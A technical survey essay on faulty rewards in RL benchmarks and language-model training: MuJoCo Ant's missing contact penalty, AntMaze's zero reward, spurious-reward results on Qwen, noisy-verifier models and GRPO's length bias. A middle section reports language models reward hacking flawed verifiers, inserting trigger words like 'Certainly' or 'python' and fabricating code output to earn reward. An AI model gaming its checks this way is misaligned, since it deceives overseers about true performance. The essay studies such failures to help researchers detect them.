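### Five years from the first report to a new default

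A Gym user ran the simulated ant with random actions and found that the last 84 of its 111 observation values, the contact forces, were always zero, although the robot was plainly touching the ground. The user reported the problem on Gym's GitHub page in June 2019, in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* (pratikac, 2019).

Another user, AlexanderGri, traced the cause to a line in MuJoCo's changelog. From version 2.0, the engine no longer ran the function that calculates these forces unless the robot's model included sensors that needed them. Gym kept reading the field that had held the forces, and nothing raised an error. AlexanderGri pointed out that the rewards for Ant and Humanoid therefore depended on the MuJoCo version.

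Gym's maintainer at the time, christopherhesse, chose to restrict the tasks to older versions of MuJoCo. Another user, DanielTakeshi, then asked whether anyone could trust papers that had used the newer version. tarod13 replied that comparing scores across MuJoCo versions was pointless, but that comparing methods under the same version was as valid as before. This is a good defence of a single self-contained experiment, but DanielTakeshi was concerned about a sequence of papers in which algorithm X sets the record on MuJoCo 1.5 and algorithm Y then beats X on 2.0. X might still be better on 1.5, but nobody would have a reason to check.

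The warning appeared in at least one paper. An appendix to *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) stated that the zeroed forces meant results could not be compared with earlier work, and the paper's experiments used MuJoCo 1.5. In another GitHub thread, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a maintainer closed a question about the zeros as a duplicate, and a user objected that contact forces were part of the reward.

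*Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported the problem again in February 2022, after 10 million random steps produced no non-zero forces. Earlier reports had been closed because downgrading MuJoCo avoided the problem. JamesKCS objected to this, since the installation instructions now told users to install MuJoCo 2.1. A proposed replacement for the simulator link also gave zeros. On MuJoCo 1.5 the forces returned, and 54 of the 84 values reached the upper limit within a million steps.

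Later that year, the maintainers could have repaired the reward for everyone in version 4. According to the release notes for Gym 0.24.0, the new environments "should have the same training curves" as version 3. That is a sensible test for accidental changes, but it does not detect faults inherited from version 3. For Ant, the maintainers had noticed that version 3 did not apply the contact forces. They made the forces optional in version 4 but left them off by default, because turning them on seemed to make performance significantly worse.

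That comparison was faulty because, as the contributor Kallinteris-Andreas pointed out, the setting added both the forces to the observations and the contact penalty to the reward. The experiment had therefore compared scores from two different reward functions. On 15 December 2022 the maintainer rodrigodelazcano agreed that the justification was wrong, apologised and promised new experiments. The discussion survives in Lightrun's copy of the GitHub thread, *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*.

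The concession shows that the experiment was confounded, but the 84 extra observations may still have hurt learning. The contact penalty can directly lower the return of a full attempt by at most 39 points, so if the return dropped by much more than that, the extra observations may have been part of the cause.

Even after conceding the error, rodrigodelazcano saw no need for a version 5 and preferred to explain the difference in the documentation. A second maintainer, pseudo-rnd-thoughts, agreed, reasoning that users who read the documentation would understand the difference. An older Farama Foundation page stated that Ant-v4 "no longer has" the contact-force problem. This was partly true, since version 4 could calculate the forces, but its default reward still left them out. Version 5, which includes the penalty by default, arrived in October 2024, more than five years after pratikac's report.

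### AntMaze: a reward that was always zero

A related environment, AntMaze, had a much more severe fault, and its maintainers fixed it sooner. In AntMaze, the same four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Farama added its version to a companion library, Gymnasium-Robotics, on 9 January 2023. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*, the reward in continuing tasks was always zero, even when the ant reached the goal.

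In a continuing task, when the ant reaches the goal, the environment moves the goal to a new place instead of ending the attempt. The code moved the goal before calculating the reward, so it compared the ant's position with a goal the ant had not yet had a chance to reach. Every policy therefore had a return of zero, and no algorithm could learn from the reward.

The corrected version, released on 18 September 2023, calculates the reward before moving the goal. It also logs success, so users can check the reward against it. The same update added a missing scale factor, without which the ant could start where the task was already complete.

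AntMaze gives reward only for reaching the goal, and an untrained ant rarely gets there, so a weak algorithm would also produce a flat line at zero. This made the fault hard to recognize, although a constant zero should otherwise be easier to spot than a missing penalty worth 0.3% of the return. The fault lasted about eight months.

### Why the flawed versions remain available

The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page recommends version 5 as the one with "the least bugs" and lists versions 2 to 4 as "maintained for reproducibility". Keeping them makes sense because if the maintainers corrected the reward inside Ant-v3, nobody could check a score already published under that name.

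In Gym 0.21, the maintainers slightly changed the Humanoid robot's model without changing the environment's version numbers. The documentation now warns that results for Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3 from before and after that release are not comparable. A reader who knows only the environment's name can't tell which version of the robot's model a paper used.

Keeping old versions also takes work. Versions 2 and 3 need mujoco-py, which is no longer maintained and by 2025 was preventing Gymnasium from supporting Python 3.13. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, the maintainers moved both versions to Gymnasium-Robotics in June 2025, where researchers can still load them with one extra package. Even versions that are kept can stop working. In Pusher, the object that the robot arm pushes was lighter than air. This caused problems with MuJoCo 3, so the maintainers disabled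 Pusher-v4 for MuJoCo 3 and corrected the object in version 5.

The faulty version 4 remains available, and its name differs from the corrected version's by one character. Researchers who need to compare new results with published version 4 scores have good reason to use version 4, and the scores they publish then give later researchers the same reason. Realism is not a reason to choose either version, since Farama says the robot models date from around 2012 and do not resemble real machines. Farama also considers even the hardest tasks solvable by standard algorithms.

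### What the fixes did to scores

Farama claims in its version 5 announcement that the corrected healthy bonus speeds up learning, but gives no figure. It does report that a separate change, removing observation values that were always zero, made training 5–7% faster with one common implementation of the PPO algorithm, though this is a gain in speed, not in score.

Scores from separate papers can't supply the missing information. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* both trained PPO on three of the same robots, but the first used Gymnasium 0.29.1, which predates version 5 of the environments, and the second used version 5.

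| Robot | Average PPO return before version 5 | Average PPO return on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,584 | 376 |
| Hopper | 3,022 | 1,621 |
| Humanoid | 477 | 197 |

These differences must come mostly from something other than the corrected rewards, such as the length of training or the algorithm's settings. Hopper has no contact penalty, and the corrected bonus lowers an attempt's score by at most 1 point, yet the scores differ by about 1,400. If the correction also speeds up learning, it should have raised the version 5 score.

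A proper test would train the same algorithm with the same settings on both versions, changing one feature at a time. For Ant, it would test the contact penalty separately from the contact observations, which version 5 also switches on by default. For Walker2d, it would account for a change in foot friction. The left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9 in versions 2 to 4, and Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page gives both as 1.9 in version 5.

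### How papers mix the versions

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) found that many publications did not specify which version of the Gym environments they used. It suggested that Gym, which OpenAI presented as a way to standardise such tasks, might have had the opposite effect. The Humanoid task also behaved differently in Gym than in rllab, an earlier library.

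Recent papers usually give the version, but they don't all use the same one. Two years after version 5 came out, *CFG-Policy* (2026) tested its method on five version 4 robots. Its ant had 27 observation values, so the contact forces were off and, under version 4's default, so was the contact penalty. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also used version 4, for Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. *GR2PO* (2026) used version 5 for Ant, Walker2d and Humanoid. Both versions are in current use, but these examples are too few to estimate how common each one is.

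When a paper compares several methods on version 4, the faults are the same for every method, so tarod13's defence applies. Problems arise when a table borrows scores from another version, or when readers assume the agent received the documented reward. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on Humanoid-v4 and gives a reward formula that includes a contact penalty. Farama says this penalty is always zero in Humanoid-v4. The formula correctly describes the intended reward, but the mismatch comes from the library, so a reviewer who compared the paper with its authors' code would probably miss it.

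A paper can also change a reward on purpose and keep the version label. *Momba* (2026) studies agents with several goals at once, and its "Ant-v4" has two rewards, one for speed in each horizontal direction. Both include a healthy bonus and a control penalty but no contact penalty, and an attempt lasts 500 steps instead of 1,000. The paper states all of this, but its scores have the same label as scores from the ordinary Ant-v4. Datasets recorded from these robots have their own version numbers, so the "-v2" in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) refers to the dataset, not the environment.

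The same version label can also refer to different code. *GR2PO* ran many simulations in parallel using EnvPool, which has its own implementation of the robots. According to EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page, this implementation follows versions 4 and 5 but still accepts the version 2 and 3 names as aliases. A researcher who loads Ant-v3 from EnvPool may therefore get different code from one who loads it from the original library.

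Automated comparison of releases can catch some such changes. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, developed a test for broken physical relations, such as a change in the energy of a system that should conserve it. They applied it to 350 pairs of releases across 11 environments and found no evidence that the physics had changed, but they did find an out-of-date position in the observations of Reacher, a MuJoCo robot-arm task. The test doesn't cover rewards, so it wouldn't detect an omitted contact penalty, which breaks none of the physical relations it checks.

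## Benchmarks on which a wrong reward still produces good results

The simulated ant's scores looked ordinary although its reward lacked the contact penalty. On some benchmarks, this can happen even when the whole reward is wrong. Researchers have replaced the reward with zeros, random numbers or its own negative, and the trained systems still performed well, so a good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the reward was right.

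### Robots trained on zero, random and negated rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Each recorded step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took recordings from two popular benchmarks, D4RL and Meta-World, and changed only the rewards. One version gave every step a reward of zero, another gave each step a random reward between 0 and 1, and a third reversed the sign of the true reward. They judged the trained agents by the true reward.

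On D4RL's one-legged hopper task, agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that produced the recordings. They also beat behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and copies the recorded actions, and sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. They stayed upright longer too, although neither the zero reward nor the negated one encouraged this. Li and colleagues saw similar effects with five algorithms and on dozens of datasets.

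Their explanation involves both the algorithms and the way people collect data. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that lead outside the recordings, where the outcomes are unknown. The recordings often stop when an attempt goes wrong, such as when a robot falls. A pessimistic agent therefore tends toward behaviour that keeps it inside long recordings, which are mostly the good ones. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

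They illustrate it with a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 point for touching a key and loses 1 for touching lava. A recording ends as soon as the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there until time runs out.

Suppose attempts last 20 steps, and the algorithm subtracts 1/√n for an action that appears n times in the data and 1 for each step the data don't cover. Most actions appear 10 times, so each has a penalty of 0.32. Staying at the key appears 400 times, so its penalty is 0.05. The algorithm then values three kinds of attempt as follows.

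| Attempt | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward, on average | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches lava at step 5 | −17.6 | −16.6 | −14.1 | −15.6 |
| Wanders for 20 steps | −6.3 | −6.3 | 3.7 | −6.3 |
| Reaches the key at step 10 and stays | −2.7 | −3.7 | 6.3 | −4.7 |

The key ranks first in every column. Even when the reward gives a point for touching lava, the agent loses far more from the 15 missing steps afterwards than it gains from the point. In the actual experiment, a pessimistic algorithm solved the grid world with all three wrong rewards. Behaviour cloning failed because it also copied steps that led to bad endings.

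Li and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let V(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and let π* be the best policy. A dataset has a strong positive bias if, for a small ε,

V(π*) − V(π) ≤ ε

for every policy π that maximises one of the wrong rewards while staying within the data. Given enough such data, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will find a nearly optimal policy from any of those rewards. The recordings must also cover everything the best policy would do. In the extreme case, where the best policy itself produced the recordings, any reward will work.

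The protection disappears when an agent can explore, since it may find the lava and collect the points. It also weakens as recordings become more varied, because the agent has more ways to do the wrong thing while staying within the data. If the recordings are biased towards bad behaviour, even the right reward may not lead to good behaviour.

On a dataset with a strong positive bias, a researcher could write the reward with the wrong sign and still publish a competitive score. Readers could not tell from the score how much the agent learned from the reward and how much from the selection of recordings.

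### Random rewards for a mathematics model

A similar puzzle appeared in language models, where the hidden help came from earlier training. Developers often train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common method, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others in its group by computing

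A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model, with progressively worse rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

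| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gave the model no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1% also worked, though the speed of learning varied. Only a probability of zero had no effect, because GRPO can't learn when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

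The effect depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

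Shao and colleagues then tested two published methods that used very little supervision. Training with either one worked about as well as training with correct rewards on Qwen models, but often failed to help other model families. The original papers had reported real gains, but on a model that also improved with random rewards.

### Clipping, memorised questions or a strong model

A random reward is as likely to make a correct answer less probable as more probable, so A averages zero. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why the scores rose anyway.

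GRPO uses clipping to limit how far a round of updates can move the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Above the upper limit, clipping blocks further increases but not decreases, so random rewards lower the probability on average. Below the lower limit, the reverse happens and they raise it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so on average random rewards can only push it up. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

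Training with random rewards reinforced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's useful tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before this training, 65% of its answers contained code, although the model couldn't run it, and 60.9% of those answers were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Afterward, 95.6% contained code. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin with a sentence about using Python, without this training, its score rose to 64.4%. The same sentence cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

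*Spurious Rewards* also reports that the steady improvement disappeared when clipping was switched off in three different ways. But results without clipping varied greatly between runs, and some runs improved by chance. The original version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, while the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation.

There is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly despite the missing text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems.

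Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, random rewards gave unstable and unreliable gains, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its results. However, the experiment changed more than the novelty of the problems. The new problems were long calculations rather than competition problems, and the correct reward now gave partial credit for near misses, while the random one was still a coin toss.

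Evidence from inside the model supports the memory explanation. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds text predictable. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to it while the full text became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues also located a group of layers involved in recalling the answers, and could raise or lower the benefit of memorisation by adjusting neurons there. On LiveMathBench, correct, incorrect and random rewards all produced a small improvement on the same questions. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to set out its solutions better.

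Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen did much better before training when they removed the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

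**Model strength.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputes both explanations. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large. But that larger signal averages zero under random rewards, so clipping could still matter over many updates if its small effect always pushes in the same direction.

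They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, that is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But n(G − n)/G is also all the useful signal a perfect verifier would provide. The formula explains why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve on average.

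Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may have seen the same test questions as the larger one, did not make similar gains. The effect therefore also occurs outside Qwen, and having seen the questions isn't enough to produce it. But the Llama result can't rule out memorisation, because Chen and colleagues report that the models this Llama model came from also showed contamination on MATH-500.

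### The dispute in late 2026

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trains on. It compares two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general training and one from slightly later, after a stage with more task-focused data had begun. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7.

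Since the answers and rewards were the same, the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems, so memorised questions can't fully explain the gains either. They conclude that random training can bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't reliably use. In another test, they replaced the questions with meaningless tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no score exceeded 23%.

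Averages matter more than best runs here, because one run of the later model rose from 13.5% to 80% while the average gain in its group was only 4.5 points. Anyone who trained once with a random reward could easily have overestimated or underestimated its effect.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and consider the cause of these gains unsettled, partly because the rival studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping could strengthen a habit of recalling answers in one model and of writing code in another. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so doubts about what Qwen scores mean affect much of the field.

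### How much a noisy verifier slows learning

A coin toss is the extreme case of a verifier that makes mistakes. A false positive accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then has an average reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong answer has an average reward of FP. The difference is

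J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN.

If a share s of the answers is right, the average reward is

s(1 − FN) + (1 − s)FP = FP + sJ.

GRPO subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward. On average, this leaves a right answer with J(1 − s) and a wrong one with −Js, where s is the share of right answers and J is 1 − FP − FN. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, so verifier errors multiply the signal by J. For example, if FP is 0.1 and FN is 0.3, then J is 0.6. When half the answers are right, the signals are 0.3 and −0.3 instead of 0.5 and −0.5. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of both signals but not their signs.

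Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to model the whole course of training. In its simplest form, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. Noise changes how long this takes, and halving J roughly doubles the number of steps. If J is zero, as with a coin toss, nothing improves on average. If J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. Learning also can't start if the model never produces a right answer.

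Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But even when J was positive, noise lowered the accuracy the model reached in limited training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 20.8% with clean rewards but only about 15% when J was 0.3. It did slightly better when most of the errors were false negatives (16.0%) than when most were false positives (14.6%).

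Other experiments in the survey broadly agree. In a study by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, the model didn't learn. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4, so a positive J doesn't guarantee learning in practice. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Training in that study ran for a fixed time and penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, so the model had less opportunity to recover.

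### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The derivation assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Real verifiers make systematic errors, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain phrase, and a model can learn to use the phrase.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of long decimals, which a program can check exactly. They added one fault at a time to the perfect verifier and kept recording the true accuracy.

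| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts near misses | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

False negatives were fairly harmless because the model could drop the rejected format and keep learning. False positives gave the model an easier way to earn the reward than getting the sum right.

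Suppose a verifier's only flaw is that it gives a reward of 1 to every answer containing the word "Certainly", and an untrained model uses the word in 2% of its answers. FP is 0.02 and J is 0.98, so the verifier seems excellent. But training makes the word more common because it is rewarded. Once every answer contains it, FP is 1 and J is 0, and learning stops because all the answers in a group get the same reward.

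The word "python" did more damage because it changed how the model worked. The model stopped adding up the numbers and instead wrote code that it couldn't run, then made up the output. Suppose its ordinary answers are right 40% of the time and so earn 0.4 on average. The answers with code are almost always wrong but always earn 1, so training replaces the ordinary method with writing code. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier and 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault.

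The faulty verifier never rejected a right answer, so J = 1 − FP could fall to zero but never below it. According to the theory of random errors, accuracy should therefore have stalled, not collapsed. Egashira and colleagues also found that accepting near misses on one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite the higher error rate. A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to what will happen during training.

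The result also shows that the same kind of flawed reward can improve one published score and ruin another, depending on the test. Shao and colleagues had deliberately rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for using the word "python", and its MATH-500 score rose because its answers with code were already more often correct than its others.

Natural verifiers have similar weaknesses. In one surveyed experiment, a language model used as the verifier tended to accept phrases that sounded like the start of an argument, and the trained model ended up answering "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training on verifiers that accept too much with training on an exact one, in a setting where a program can check both a decision and the reason for it. One of the overly accepting verifiers reduced the true reward in every repeated run, and a second, built differently,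 did more damage. Weak test suites for code can also accept wrong answers.

Occasional access to a perfect verifier helps only partly. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every 10 steps meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using one every 2 steps. Even then, the model kept using the trigger.

### Four verifiers for the same answers

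Even in mathematics, where answers look easy to verify, a simple program may not recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, then checked whether verifiers still accepted them. Any rejection was therefore a false negative. Across 307,420 verdicts, the four widely used verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers.

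Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. Under the default settings for LaTeX answers, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answer forms that the verifier was supposed to handle. One configuration also wrongly accepted whole-number answers that were off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

If the verifiers rejected a model's own correct answers at the rates in the audit and accepted no wrong ones, J would range from about 0.54 to 0.95. The gap would probably be smaller in real training, because Xin's rewrites include forms a model may rarely use and models learn to avoid rejected formats. Still, two papers can both report a reward of 1 for a correct answer while their code computes substantially different rewards, and naming the library wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

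### Training with a wrong reward on purpose

These experiments suggest a simple control, which is to train once with the intended reward and once with a deliberately wrong one, keeping everything else the same, and report the difference. Li and colleagues recommend this for offline learning, where the score under wrong rewards can measure the bias in a dataset. For language models, Gupta and Joshi recommend using random and format-based rewards as baselines and testing on more than one model family and on questions newer than the model.

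Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raises its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, while random rewards raise it by 21.4, a difference of 7.7 points. A paper that reported only the 29.1-point gain would make readers far too confident that the reward caused it. The 7.7-point difference does not isolate the reward's contribution either, because the model trained with random rewards may improve in a different way, such as by writing more code, that the correct reward would eventually replace.

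A small difference means that the benchmark can't provide much evidence about the reward. The reward may still be right, since even a perfect reward would show a small difference on recordings made by an expert. A large difference shows that the reward matters, but the reward may still have serious faults. For example, the ant's reward without its contact penalty would presumably beat a random reward easily when the ant learns by trial and error, because it still rewards moving forward.

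The choice of wrong reward also matters. A reward of zero is a demanding control for offline algorithms, which can still learn from the recordings, but it gives GRPO nothing to learn from. A negated reward is a harder test, although it can push a score below its starting point and so exaggerate the difference between the correct and wrong rewards. A random reward avoids both problems, but its results vary between runs, so it needs many repetitions, which for large language models could cost more than the original experiment. Testing a small model from another family, or using newly written questions, would be a cheaper first check.

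A random-reward control can't replace an independent measure of success. With the "python" fault, the faulty verifier would have given a nearly perfect score at the end of training, far above the score from a random reward. Egashira and colleagues saw the collapse only because they also checked every sum with the intact verifier.

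## Language-model training: loss functions copied between code libraries

A verifier's reward changes a language model only through a loss function, which determines how much each token of an answer gains or loses in probability. The loss can therefore train the model toward a different objective even when every reward is correct. Many research groups take their loss functions from a few shared libraries. Researchers have found two faults in that code, one involving the length of an answer and the other involving a penalty meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

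### From a reward to an update

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a training method from 2017. The model writes an answer one token at a time, and every token receives an advantage A, which is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse. For an answer o with |o| tokens, training maximises the average of

J(PPO) = Σₜ min[ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ]

where the sum runs over all |o| tokens. The ratio ρₜ is the probability of token t under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. Clipping limits this ratio, and ε, often 0.2, sets the limits. Programs usually minimise a loss, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

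PPO normally needs a second trained model to estimate the advantages. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without this model by comparing G answers to the same question. As in the random-reward experiments, all the tokens of answer i share one advantage, Aᵢ, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

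Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, write the full objective as the average of

J(GRPO) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βD(π, π_ref).

The last term is a penalty. D measures how far the trained model π has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

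GRPO's formula, unlike PPO's, divides by the length of each answer and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both divisions bias training.

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length in tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token is penalised by 1/100 = 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and over many updates wrong answers tend to grow longer. For right answers, the division favours brevity because each token of a short answer gets a larger boost.

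Liu and colleagues also checked how five open-source projects had programmed PPO: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the loss by the length of the answer, although the PPO formula sums it over the tokens. This implementation error existed before DeepSeek published GRPO and persisted afterwards in SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which appeared in 2025.

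With GRPO, division by response length became part of a published formula. Code that divides by length implements GRPO faithfully, so a reviewer comparing it with the paper would find no discrepancy. There is no evidence that GRPO's designers took the division from PPO code, though they could have, since that code came first.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit came from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Pretraining programs pack text into blocks of a fixed length and average the loss over each block. Dividing by this constant length makes the calculation more stable and treats every token alike. A programmer who reuses the averaging step for reinforcement learning divides by the length of each answer, which varies. Liu and colleagues offer no code history to support this guess.

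Whether the five libraries' losses differ from PPO also depends on which version of PPO counts as the original. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines PPO with an average over the tokens, and by that definition the libraries were correct. The length bias is the same either way, because the number of tokens still varies.

### Longer answers read as better reasoning

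The bias attracted attention because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on example answers. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and it often reconsidered its own work. Many researchers took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply, and several replication projects reported the same growth. Two of them, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, used PPO. The PPO formula given by Liu and colleagues has no length bias, but the code in both projects added one.

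To test how much of the growth came from the bias, Liu and colleagues removed both divisions. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each method. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, so the bias can't explain all of the growth. But under GRPO they kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was similar.

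A Llama model with extra training on mathematical text shows how the misreading could arise. Under GRPO, its scores and answer lengths rose together, which looks like the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO curbed the increase in length.

R1-Zero's self-questioning wasn't entirely new. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to produce R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers. Self-questioning was more frequent in R1-Zero's answers, but Liu and colleagues found that this did not necessarily make them more accurate.

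### Extra weight for lopsided questions

Dividing by the standard deviation biases how GRPO weights whole questions. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question and one is right. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(1/8 × 7/8) ≈ 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies every advantage by about 3.0. If four answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2.0. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right.

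The effect is milder than the multipliers suggest. Before the division, the sizes of the eight advantages add up to 1.75 for the question with one right answer and 4 for the question with four. Afterwards, they add up to 5.3 and 8. The question with four right answers still has more influence, but the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.5.

GRPO can learn only from problems with mixed results, and these may be a minority. Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets and found mixed results on only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other.

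Removing the division may also have a drawback. Lambert points out that the division can matter when a model needs to learn from problems where only one sampled answer is right. In the example, that answer has an advantage of 2.6 with the division and 0.875 without it.

### Experiments in which the length correction mattered little

Mu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on either only its wrong answers or only its right ones. Training on one kind at a time should make the length bias easy to see, since the two kinds push length in opposite directions. They then repeated the training without the bias.

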